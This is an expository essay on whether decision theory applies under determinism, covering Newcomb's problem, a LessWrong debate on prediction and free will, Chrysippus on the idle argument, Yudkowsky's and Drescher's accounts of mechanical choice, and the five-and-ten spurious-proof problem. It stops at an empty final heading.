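# Does Decision Theory Apply to Atoms or to Agents?

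## What does decision theory say, and what does physics seem to leave out?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything with beliefs and aims that picks among acts, usually a person but sometimes an organisation. Physical theories describe matter and the laws by which it changes, without mentioning beliefs, aims or choices. People are made of matter, so every choice is also a physical event, and philosophers disagree about how the two descriptions fit together. Some hold that decision theory is about a process of reasoning, not about any particular body that carries it out. Others think that if physical laws already fix what such a process will do, nothing is left to decide. Others think nobody could give up talk of agents and decisions, whatever physicists discover.

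### Options, states and expected utility

Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, describes the field as the theory of goal-directed behaviour when there are options to choose between. Its normative branch is about how a rational agent would choose, taking the agent's goals as given. For example, it can help a general who wants to win a war work out how to win, but not decide whether to want to win.

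A decision problem starts with a list of *options*, the acts the agent considers choosing. Theorists usually assume that the list is complete and that the agent can choose only one option. (Someone deciding between a morning lecture and an evening concert therefore has at least three options, because they could go to both.) *States* are the ways the world might be, as far as the agent knows, that affect how an act turns out. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's *utility* is a number that represents how good the agent thinks it is. A *credence* is the agent's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that the world is in a given state.

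The options ranked in decision theory are coarse descriptions of acts from the agent's point of view. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines a walker who finds a berry bush and cannot tell whether the fruit is blueberry or poisonous tutsan. Even if it is blueberry, the option the walker evaluates cannot be "eat a blueberry", because that description leaves out the risk of poisoning. The option has to be something like "eat a berry from this bush". A complete physical description of the act would be even less suitable, because it would contain a vast number of facts the walker doesn't know.

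Hansson's standard example is whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of 15 in any weather, since the agent's clothes stay dry but the suitcase is heavy. Leaving it at home has a utility of 18 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the agent's credence in each state. At a 10% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, against 15 for taking it, so a rational agent leaves it. At a 50% chance, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so a rational agent takes it. The two options tie when the chance of rain is one in six.

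Umbrellas don't affect the weather, but the simple recipe goes wrong when the states depend on the act. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass her exam, and also if she is going to fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this case to show that the states must be independent of the acts, and adds that "independent" can mean causally or probabilistically independent. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about which kind of independence matters.

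*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks options by the outcomes they would cause. It requires states on which the act has no influence. For the student these might be that she would pass whether or not she studied, that she would pass only if she studied, and that she would fail either way. The expected utility of an act *a* is then the sum, over all such states *s*, of credence times utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

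*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks options by how good the news would be that one had chosen them. It can keep the student's own states, "pass" and "fail", and let their weights vary with the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the agent's credence in the state *s*, supposing she does *a*. It is defined as P(s and a) divided by P(a), which requires P(a) to be above zero.

The choice of formula usually makes no difference. In the textbook's example, the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she does not, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. The evidential formula gives studying an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. The causal formula gives the same two numbers if her credences in its three states are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Studying is evidence that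 she will pass because it helps her pass, and in most of life, acts that are evidence of an outcome also help to cause it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chose, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

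| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. By the evidential formula, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is not:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

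EDT therefore ranks one-boxing far ahead. CDT uses two states, "the box is full" and "the box is empty", because nothing the agent does now can change the contents. Let *q* be her credence that the box is full. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. So CDT ranks two-boxing ahead by $1,000, whatever the value of *q*.

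With these sums in the boxes, EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the disagreement arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. It also arises when the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, as Neal (2026) stipulates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal also stipulates that the participant has ample time to think after the boxes are filled.

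One-boxers argue that agents who take one box tend to end up richer. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates that an agent who reliably follows EDT can expect $990,000 from the game, and one who follows CDT $11,000. Two-boxers answer that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw there. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers who answered favoured one box and 39% two. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 21% favoured one box and 73% two. Yudkowsky and Soares reach one-boxing through a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), which ranks each option by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure selected it wherever the procedure is carried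 out.

Whichever side is right, a predictor who cannot see the future must base a reliable forecast on something present in the agent or her history before she enters the room. Neal nonetheless insists that participants are free to reconsider and reach a new conclusion. This is freedom in the ordinary sense, Neal adds, which need not imply that physics leaves the result open.

### Determinism and levels of description

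A predictor who is right 99% of the time may be using only a small fraction of the physical facts. Determinism is the thesis that all the physical facts at one time, together with the laws of nature, fix the state of the world at every other time. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* mentions only later times, but according to the entry, the present generally also fixes the past in deterministic physical theories.

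The physical description has to be complete, because even a full inventory of the solar system can leave out something that affects what a person does a month later. Suppose that Mary stays outdoors longer than she meant to because a bright star has caught her eye. A month earlier, that starlight had not yet reached the solar system. A complete physical description of a system at a time is called a *microstate*. In classical mechanics, it would include the position and velocity of every particle.

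Determinism does not imply fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, though people often confuse the two. If a student's passing an exam follows from the state of the world a century ago, it does so through her studying and whatever went on in her head when she decided to study. Determinism also differs from predictability. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so fast that no being inside a deterministic world could calculate that world's future in full, while parts of an indeterministic world might be easy to forecast.

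Whether our world is deterministic is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that the basic equation of quantum mechanics is normally taken to be perfectly deterministic. The theory has a reputation for refuting determinism because it gives only a probability that a given radium atom will decay within the hour, but chance enters on interpretations that add a further process, the "collapse" of the quantum state during measurement, and several interpretations do without it. Randomness by itself would not restore choice either. According to an argument in the same encyclopedia's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, if an agent with exactly the same past might have gone either way, nothing about her explains which way she went, and the difference looks like luck.

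The dispute also depends on the idea of a *level of description*, a vocabulary for describing a system. A pocket calculator has at least two. An engineer can describe its voltages and switches, while a shopkeeper can describe it as adding 6,288 to 1,048 and getting 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two working calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, will give the same answer to the same sum. The arithmetical description fits both and leaves out the differences between their circuits. It also allows for mistakes, which the circuit description does not. If a cosmic ray strikes the chip and the display reads 7,337, the calculator has added incorrectly, but every electron has still obeyed the laws of physics.

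People can also be described in more than one way. In the encyclopedia's discussion of determinism, Ted gets up during a televised football game to fetch a beer. A physicist could in principle give the microstate of Ted and his living room. Ted's friends would say that he is thirsty, believes there is beer in the fridge and has decided to get one. They are describing an *agent-level state*, a description in terms of beliefs, aims and acts, which a vast number of different microstates could realise. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ted fetches the beer, but only by entailing the entire physical state of affairs at that later time, including his thirst and the refrigerator.

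The comparison with the calculator fails in one respect. Describing Ted as deciding does seem to suppose that he might have stayed on the sofa, whereas we can describe a calculator as adding without supposing that it might have displayed a different total while working properly.

### The puzzle

Decision theory compares an agent's options, so it needs at least two. If determinism is true, the microstate of the world before the agent starts to deliberate already fixes which one of her options will occur. This raises the question of what the theory is comparing.

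The difficulty also affects the formulas. If an agent in Newcomb's problem is going to take both boxes, then under determinism the laws and the past together rule out one-boxing, yet EDT still assigns it a value of $990,000. CDT has a similar problem. One early version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, weights outcomes by the probability of a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Here the counterfactual is about what the opaque box would hold if the agent took it alone. She will not take it alone, and under determinism she would have needed a different past or different laws to do so.

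There are several answers. Eliminativists hold that agents and decisions are not real, so there is nothing to compare and talk of choosing is at best a manner of speaking. Compatibilists hold that choices can be real, or free, even if determinism is true, so they need to explain what it means to say that someone could have chosen otherwise. Some philosophers look for the alternatives at the agent level, because one agent-level state might leave several acts open even though each microstate beneath it leaves only one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the comparison to be between possible outputs of a *decision procedure*, which is the process that turns beliefs, aims and options into a choice, described by what it computes. Any number of *instances*, which are particular bodies or machines, may carry out the same procedure. Another view is that the options are open from the standpoint of the agent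 who is still deliberating, who cannot treat her own choice as just another fact to look up.

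## Does an agent whose choice can be predicted still have a decision to make?

Some people deny that Newcomb's problem contains a decision. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, counts them as a third camp beside the one-boxers and the two-boxers. He calls them "the Wittgensteins", after the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who traced many philosophical puzzles to misused language. Coelho (2025) argues in *against newcomb* that Newcomb's problem never happens, and that anyone who believes they are in it should think again. Coelho quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote that the situation, in its intended interpretation, "simply cannot occur".

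Nina Panickssery defended a related view in *Decision theory when you can't make decisions*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 1 November 2025. She claims that if the predictor exists, the participant is not really choosing, but she does not claim that the predictor is impossible. The comments began with free will and moved on to the level of description at which decision theory applies.

### Prediction and freedom

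According to Panickssery, Newcomb's problem looks like a paradox only because people assume free choice in a set-up that rules it out. On this view, an agent has no freedom over an act that someone can predict perfectly, or even reliably better than chance. Asking what the participant should choose would then be as confused as asking what an already wired circuit should output.

Panickssery argues that an agent lacks free will over a particular act if someone can predict it with better than random accuracy no matter how hard the agent tries to prevent this. She does not argue that nobody has free will. Two examples show why the agent's efforts to prevent prediction matter. If a friend predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow, and you do, you may still have got up freely, because you were not trying to prove the friend wrong. But suppose the friend bets you $100,000 that she can predict,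 a day ahead, which side of the bed you will leave each morning for a month, and be right more than 75% of the time. If the friend wins, Panickssery concludes that you were not freely choosing the side, since you could not behave unpredictably even with that much money at stake.

Panickssery thinks a brain scanner that detects your decision a second before you move is irrelevant. Moving takes time, and a scanner that detects a decision already made has not predicted it. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the boxes before the participant has decided. Another commenter doubted that a physical agent has any sharp boundary between being undecided and having decided.

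The bet is a poor test of freedom. You could toss a fair coin every morning and let it determine which side of the bed you leave from. A predictor who couldn't foresee the tosses would then have about one chance in 380 of being right on more than 75% of the mornings in a 30-day month. Losing the bet therefore suggests that your behavior wasn't random, unless your friend can foresee coin tosses. But being random isn't the same as choosing, and a sleeper who obeys a coin has, if anything, given up choosing a side.

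The clause about trying also makes the principle harder to apply to Newcomb's problem. A participant who intends to take one box wants the predictor to forecast her correctly, so its success with her shows no more about her freedom than your friend's success in predicting that you would get up. Two-boxers have a motive to fool the predictor, but we can't tell from a record of 99% accuracy how hard they tried, or whether they could have succeeded with more effort. One commenter complained that the word "try" obscured much of the difficulty. Panickssery could stipulate that nobody can fool the predictor, whatever they do, but most versions of the problem don't include that stipulation.

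### The sorted prisoner's dilemma

Panickssery also describes a case without boxes. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In her version, an algorithm has watched your behaviour for many years and has classified you as a "cooperator" or a "defector". It has then put you in a group with other people of the same type, and everyone knows that it is very accurate. The members of the group must each cooperate or defect without talking to one another. These are your winnings:

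| | Everyone else cooperates | Some of the others defect | Everyone else defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| You defect | $200 | $200 | $0 |

Defecting never pays less than cooperating and sometimes pays more. If you are grouped with cooperators, defecting gets you $200 instead of $100, and if you are grouped with defectors, you get nothing either way. Yet people in the cooperators' groups generally receive $100 and people in the defectors' groups receive nothing. The setup closely resembles Newcomb's problem, with sorting people into groups taking the place of filling the box.

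Panickssery argues that if you had free will, your choice in the group could be completely independent of your past behaviour. You could be a perfect cooperator until the last minute and then defect. Anyone who replies that the algorithm would have foreseen the switch is assuming that people cannot change in the moment what type of person they are, and she counts that as a world without free choice.

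Requiring an agent to decouple her choice from her past is a demanding standard. Suppose that someone cooperates because she thinks it would be shabby to cheat people who are trusting her. Her past behaviour expresses the same conviction, so the algorithm classifies her correctly. To meet the standard, she would have to be able to act independently of the conviction that gives her a reason to cooperate. Many people, including compatibilists, would say that she chose *because* of her convictions, and that this is why her friends could predict her choice. One commenter remarked that the replies to Panickssery were just compatibilism about free will, which is not an unusual position.

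### If free, take both boxes

Panickssery's advice depends on whether you have free will. If you do, she argues, you should take both boxes, because either the predictor expected you to take one, and you can trick it, or it expected you to take both, and you may as well. If you don't, there is no decision to make. You are either the type of person who one-boxes or the type who two-boxes, and you can only hope to be the first. Panickssery grants that someone who could bind herself in advance to one-boxing should do so, but adds that this person would then have nothing left to choose when the boxes arrived.

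In the comments she extends this two-case argument to people who are unsure which case they are in. If an algorithm predetermines your actions, it doesn't matter what you feel you are choosing. If no algorithm does, you should choose whatever improves your current position, which means taking both boxes. She concludes that anyone even slightly unsure should act as if they are free.

The argument depends on two premises. The first, that a free agent ought to two-box, rests on the same reasoning as CDT. The second is that a predetermined agent has nothing to decide. Panickssery's critics in the comments mostly attacked the second.

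### The calculator and the upload

One commenter answered that a person whose choice is predicted still makes a decision. If you take both boxes, *you* determine that the predictor forecast two-boxing, and other people's knowledge of the laws of physics doesn't change that. The commenter compared the agent to a sum. When someone enters 71 + 12, a calculator's circuits cause it to print 83, but 83 is the right answer regardless of what the circuits or any particular calculator do. Any number of calculators will agree on it without communicating, like the two in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. The commenter suggested that a person's decision and an accurate forecast of it can agree in the same way, because both depend on the same decision procedure.

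The rejoinder was short. It would be meaningless, Panickssery's side of the exchange insisted, to discuss whether the calculator *should* print 83 or 84.

A calculator should print 83 in the sense that 84 would be a mistake, but nobody would try to persuade it, because it can't weigh reasons. If a friend gives a person a good argument for taking one box, she may take one box partly because of that argument. This could happen even in a deterministic world, where the argument would be one more input to her decision procedure. The calculator analogy therefore explains how a process can determine a result that circuits also produce, but it leaves out the person's ability to weigh advice, which is what gives advice its point.

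The commenter's next example deals with this better. Imagine that engineers "upload" a person, which means copying her mind onto computers in a data centre, where it runs as an algorithm. If she then has to make a choice, she still has to think about it. That her algorithm is predetermined doesn't give her the answer in advance, and she has to work it out, as the commenter put it, "the hard way". The commenter concluded that choosing consists in this process of working out what to do, and does not require an ability to do otherwise that an upload would lack. (The commenter added that an agent who somehow learned the forecast could defy it, so a predictor can rely on its knowledge only while it keeps that knowledge from the agent.)

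Another commenter asked whether Panickssery rejected the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Someone who rejects it can deny that an upload would think or choose. But the example doesn't depend on computers. If determinism is true, a person with an ordinary brain is in the same position. The state of her brain and surroundings settles what she will do, and she still has to make up her mind.

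Panickssery thought that this changed the subject. Decision theory is traditionally about which option you should pick when you face several at a given time, not which algorithm you would prefer to be running at that time. Picking an algorithm is like committing beforehand, which the problem doesn't allow. Nobody disputes that a hard-coded one-boxer does better than a hard-coded two-boxer. The commenter replied that the picker is already an algorithm, and that it picks an action rather than an algorithm.

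This reply succeeds, because a person can carry out a fixed procedure without having selected it, just as she can reason from a character she never chose. But it doesn't establish that the procedure should pick one-boxing, since a causal decision theorist could accept the whole reply and still recommend taking both boxes.

### Atoms, algorithms and options

Panickssery then restated her opponents' position as she understood it. On this view, a choice is "discovered" rather than made, when the agent runs a procedure and finds out what it was always going to yield. This feels just like choosing to the agent, who couldn't have known the result before running the procedure. Correct decision theory describes the procedures whose results we would be happiest to discover.

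She objected that this moves down a level of abstraction and makes the concepts of decision theory meaningless. She accepted that on some level "we are just atoms following the laws of physics". On that level there are no agents, identities or decisions. We could only talk about which configurations of atoms we prefer, and agree that we prefer the ones in which we get more money. But she denied that this is the right level for decision theory, since nobody thinks about their own decisions that way. She wrote that decision theory is about the output of one specific procedure, which is to consider all available options and pick the best one in the moment.

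The commenter did not defend the atomic level either, and argued in the replies that an agent is better understood as an abstract computation than as an object within physics. On this view, the laws of physics merely carry out what the decision procedure settles. The commenter also rejected the word "discovered", because the procedure makes the choice, and said the procedure isn't separate from the person, because people are their decision procedures when they choose. Most of the options a person considers never happen, but that is true of any choice.

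Both sides agree that decision theory is not about atoms. They disagree about whether calling the chooser a fixed algorithm still describes her as an agent. Panickssery thinks that describing a person as an algorithm with a predetermined output treats her as an object of prediction, much as a physicist might, while the commenter thinks it describes her making a decision.

Part of the trouble is that "algorithm" can refer to descriptions at different levels. A list of the instructions that a processor executes need not mention options, beliefs or aims. "Compare the options and pick the best" also describes an algorithm, but it mentions options and ranks them. It is almost word for word Panickssery's account of what decision theory studies, and the commenter called it a reasonable decision procedure. If this is the kind of algorithm in question, then saying that someone carries it out still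 describes them at the level of an agent.

The remaining dispute is over the word "available". Panickssery holds that until the moment of decision an agent must be able, "logically and physically", to take some other option. If only one act is physically possible, the others were never available, and the agent has no alternatives from which to pick the best. Another commenter gave a much less demanding account, in which decision theory takes observations and a model of the world and returns an action. The problem statement supplies the available options, which in Newcomb's problem are taking one box and taking two. The theory can then rank the two options before anyone settles whether both are physically possible, though one might ask how the ranking helps an agent who can only do one of them.

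An agent who can predict her own choice can still evaluate it. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, considers someone who knows she has the character of a one-boxer. She can infer that the predictor has almost certainly put the million in the opaque box, and that she will leave the $1,000 behind. Pruss thinks she should take both boxes anyway, and that there is nothing strange about this, because weakness of will is common and people often foresee that they won't do the rational thing. One-boxers will disagree with the verdict, but they can still accept that a person may expect to do something and ask whether she ought to do it. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), predicting and deciding both give a person a view of her own future, but a prediction rests on evidence about what is likely, while a decision rests on her reasons for acting.

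### The idle argument

The claim that a predetermined agent has nothing to decide resembles a much older argument that Cicero reports in *On Fate*, in a passage that *The Lazy Argument* gives in Latin and English. The argument is that if you are destined to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are destined not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is destined, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The Greeks called this the *idle* or *lazy argument* because, as David Buller explains in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, believing it could lead to a life of inaction.

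The argument was directed against the Stoics, philosophers who held that everything happens by fate. In the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* notes on it, "fated" means only that something is produced by a fully determined network of causes.

The mistake lies in the words "whether or not". *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) generalises the opening premise to any future event E and any related act: if E will occur, then E will occur whether or not you act. On one reading, this means only that, given that E will occur, the future contains E and either your act or your failure to act. That is trivially true, but it leaves open that E will occur *because* you act. On the other reading, it is a counterfactual: E would have occurred even if you had not acted. That would make the act pointless, but it doesn't follow from the fact that E will occur. A patient who will recover because a doctor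 treats her might well have died without treatment. The argument seems to work because people accept the premise on the trivial reading and draw the conclusion from the counterfactual one. Uzquiano's *Fatalism* finds a similar mistake in other arguments for fatalism, which infer that a statement about the future is necessary from the fact that it is true.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, gave much the same diagnosis in terms of fate. Cicero reports that he distinguished simple events from those that are fated together, or *co-fated*. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Similarly, a patient's recovery and her call to the doctor may be co-fated, in which case the call is part of how she recovers.

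An opponent could apply the same argument to the decision itself and say that if the patient is fated to call the doctor, she will call whether or not she decides to. Chrysippus can reply, as before, that the decision is co-fated with the call, because people usually call doctors as a result of deciding to. If she didn't bother to decide because she thought the call was fated, she would be removing one of its causes.

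### What is left of the two-case argument

Panickssery's argument gives sound advice in everyday cases, which is an advantage over the ancient argument for idleness. A patient who followed Panickssery's argument would call the doctor. If she is free, the doctor may help, and if she isn't, she loses nothing by acting as if she were.

But Panickssery's argument shares a faulty step with the ancient one. Panickssery says if an algorithm predetermines your actions, it doesn't matter what you feel you are choosing. That would be true if the act were going to happen whether or not you deliberated, but normally it isn't. Suppose someone reads Panickssery's post, finds it convincing and takes both boxes. Even if all this was predetermined, she took both boxes because the post convinced her, and she might well have taken one if she had rejected it. Her conclusion affected what she did, so Chrysippus's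 reply refutes the claim that deliberation is pointless for a predetermined agent.

Chrysippus's examples show that deliberation can matter to an act under determinism, but they don't show which boxes the agent in Newcomb's problem should take. Calling a doctor helps to cause a recovery, whereas taking one box does nothing to put the million in it. Her act and the million go together because both depend on what she was like before the predictor filled the boxes. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat a good outcome that comes with her act but isn't caused by it.

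The disagreement also affects what someone should do if she is unsure whether she is free. Let *p* be her credence that her choice is predetermined and that the predictor is 99% accurate, and suppose that otherwise she is free and the forecast has no connection with what she does. (Assume too that neither choice would be evidence about which of these cases she is in.) In the predetermined case, EDT ranks one-boxing ahead by $979,000, as in the original problem. In the free case, two-boxing leads by $1,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing whenever

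p × $979,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,

which holds if *p* is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. A slight doubt about her freedom would be enough to make her take one box, which is the opposite of what Panickssery recommends to people who are slightly unsure. CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000 in both cases, but then it has no need to set the predetermined case aside. The two-case argument adds nothing to CDT's reasoning, and an evidential decision theorist has no reason to accept it.

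None of this refutes Panickssery's claim about alternatives. Chrysippus shows that deliberation can have effects in a world governed by fate, as the movements of a clock can, but not that the person deliberating has more than one act open to her. Around AD 200, the philosopher Alexander of Aphrodisias argued against the Stoics that people deliberate only about what they take to be in their power to do or not to do, so if everything is fated, they deliberate in vain. Panickssery similarly requires that an agent be logically and physically able to take another option. To meet this requirement, the commenter would have to explain in what sense a procedure that was always going to yield two-boxing could have yielded one-boxing instead.

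## What does it mean that a deterministic procedure could have chosen otherwise?

Panickssery's requirement seems to leave a deterministic procedure with only one option. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed FDT with Soares, addressed this worry in a series of blog posts in 2008. He proposed that "could" describes a stage in an agent's search for a plan. In this sense, an agent could perform any of several acts, even if physics allows only one of them.

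Implementing this idea in a program raises a further difficulty. The program has to predict what would follow from acts it will never perform, and if it has enough information about itself, some of those predictions are badly wrong. The standard example is a program that takes a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten.

### Physics and the person

In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky suggests that determinism seems to threaten choice because people picture it wrongly. They imagine a diagram with arrows from "Me" and "Physics" to "Future". In this picture, if physics fully determines the future, "Me" has no effect on it. Yudkowsky thinks this picture is rarely an explicit belief, but it makes certain arguments sound reasonable, such as the claim, common in press releases about brain scans, that your brain makes your decisions and you do not.

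The corrected diagram puts "Me" inside "Physics" because a person's thoughts are physical processes, and physics determines the future partly through them. We don't ask whether a hand or its fingers, thumb and palm picked something up, because we can see that they make up the hand. We can't see atoms making up a person in the same way, so it is easy to treat the atoms and the person as competing causes.

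Yudkowsky goes further and says that choice *requires* determinism, at least in some parts of the universe. If a person's acts didn't follow lawfully from what she wanted and believed, she wouldn't control them. This requirement is probably too strong, since someone whose body carried out 99% of her decisions would still have a good deal of control. But a reliable connection between deciding and acting does seem necessary.

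The corrected picture fits well with Chrysippus's view that deliberation is one of the causes of what happens. But it doesn't yet provide any alternatives, because a person who is part of a deterministic world still does only one thing at a time.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky asks what arrangement of matter would make it true that there are three apples on a table and there could be four. It is hard to say how that arrangement would differ from one where there are three apples and there couldn't be four. He concludes that possibility belongs to our representation of the world, much as a probability of one half belongs to someone who hasn't yet looked at a flipped coin.

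He finds a model for this in early planning programs. Such a program starts with the present situation, a goal and a list of acts, and collects the situations it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can label Berkeley "reachable" without anyone making the trip. It gives the acts themselves this label at the start, because otherwise the search could not begin. It can also label situations "impossible" once it has ruled them out.

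Yudkowsky hypothesizes that human brains carry out a search of this kind, and that a person experiences the label "reachable" as the feeling that she could do the act. When she hears that the world is deterministic, she concludes that every act but one should be labeled "impossible", which conflicts with the labels her planning has produced. But determinism doesn't make those labels wrong, because they record what her search has found so far.

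According to Yudkowsky, "I could do this" is short for "I could do this *if I wanted*". In this sense, a person standing on a cliff could jump, even though it may be physically impossible that she will, because it is physically impossible that she will want to. Yudkowsky separates this sense of "could" from one that expresses probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which is true of many people who could not have one whenever they wanted.

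*The Ultimate Source* traces the feeling of freedom to two conditions: the agent doesn't yet know what she will decide, and her planning has labelled more than one act reachable. Someone in a locked cell lacks the second condition, and someone whose decision is so forced that she never felt uncertain lacks the first. It also denies that a person's upbringing makes her decisions for her, even if it fully explains them. If she runs into a burning building, the comics she read as a child may have helped to make her brave, but their writers never weighed up whether to run into that building.

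However, a label can be mistaken. A prisoner who doesn't know that the door is locked may wrongly label the corridor reachable. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a related point in a 1988 posting to AIList Digest, an online discussion of artificial intelligence. In a real decision, the result of comparing the alternatives has to govern what the agent does, so a robot that has already fallen off a cliff cannot decide to stop falling. Saying that someone could have done otherwise therefore means that she would have done otherwise if her comparison had come out the other way. This is a claim about the world as well as about her feelings, but it is also a counterfactual, so the account now depends on counterfactuals that it hasn't explained.

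### A machine that chooses

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended the idea of mechanical choice in *Good and Real* (2006) and again in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In the talk, he describes a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will ever happen in it. A simulated agent in this world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. With invented payoffs, its decision procedure might be:

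```
right = predict("move right")    # fruit: 10
left  = predict("move left")     # a fall: -100
if right >= left:
    return "move right"
else:
    return "move left"
```

The first line calculates a payoff of 10 for moving right. The second calculates a payoff of −100 for moving left, a move the program never makes. The program then compares the two numbers and returns "move right", as it will on every run where the fruit and the cliff are in these places.

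The second number still affects the agent's choice. If the cliff were replaced by a larger helping of fruit, worth 20, the second line would yield 20 and the agent would go left. The fall never happens, but the prediction of a fall is a real event in the computer and helps cause the agent to move right. As Drescher puts it, the agent's reasoning about moving left ensures that it doesn't move left.

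Drescher calls this process "choice." He compares the objection that no choice really occurs because the outcome was already fixed to the claim that a computer doesn't really add up a list of numbers because the total was already fixed. He also points out that a designer who wanted agents to achieve their goals would give them a process like this one, since fatalistic agents would get less fruit.

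McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes the same process in formal logic. One part of the mechanism works out the possible acts and their consequences, and a second part selects the act whose consequences the agent prefers. His example is "greedy John", whose two acts would leave him with $2 million or $1 million. The first part describes a branching future, even though the whole mechanism is deterministic.

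On this view, whether something chooses depends on how it works inside as well as on what it does. A tic-tac-toe program that compares moves has free will in McCarthy's limited sense, but a program that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. Yudkowsky remarks that a decision procedure can't save effort by just giving the only output it is ever going to give. The table program can skip the work only because somebody worked out the entries beforehand.

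Panickssery could reply that this only describes the appearance of an alternative. The program above could not physically have returned "move left" in its situation. Drescher and Yudkowsky would agree, but deny that choosing requires that ability. They have shown that a deterministic mechanism can use information about several acts to settle on one, which answers the objection that it has nothing to compare.

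### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in Drescher's example gets its predictions from a function called "predict", but the program doesn't define how that function works. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how a natural way of defining it can fail.

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rules of its universe, where it keeps whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes $10, it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

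The explanation depends on two facts about formal logic. The first is that once an "if" clause has been disproved, any conditional that begins with it can be proved. Suppose someone has proved that the agent does not take the $10. If she now assumes that it does, she has a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, a rule called the *principle of explosion*, so she can derive "the agent gets $0". She has then proved "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". Logicians count such a conditional as true whenever its first part is false.

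The second fact is *Löb's theorem*. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. An article in the journal Inference calls this surprising, because one might expect a sound system to prove such a conditional for every statement, including those it can't prove.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument goes as follows:

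1. Suppose that P is provable. Then a long enough search will find a proof of it.
2. P gives the $5 bill a higher payoff than the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays out $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's system can carry out steps 1 to 4, and therefore proves this conditional.
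6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0", and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. The proof contains no logical error, but the statement is true only in the logician's sense, since the agent *would have got* $10 if it had taken the $10.

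Removing the rule that makes $10 the default may not solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs of both acts and then takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it will probably get this case right, because the correct proof is very short. But as *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also warns, a spurious proof is more likely to come first in a more complicated universe.

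### Uncertainty and experiment

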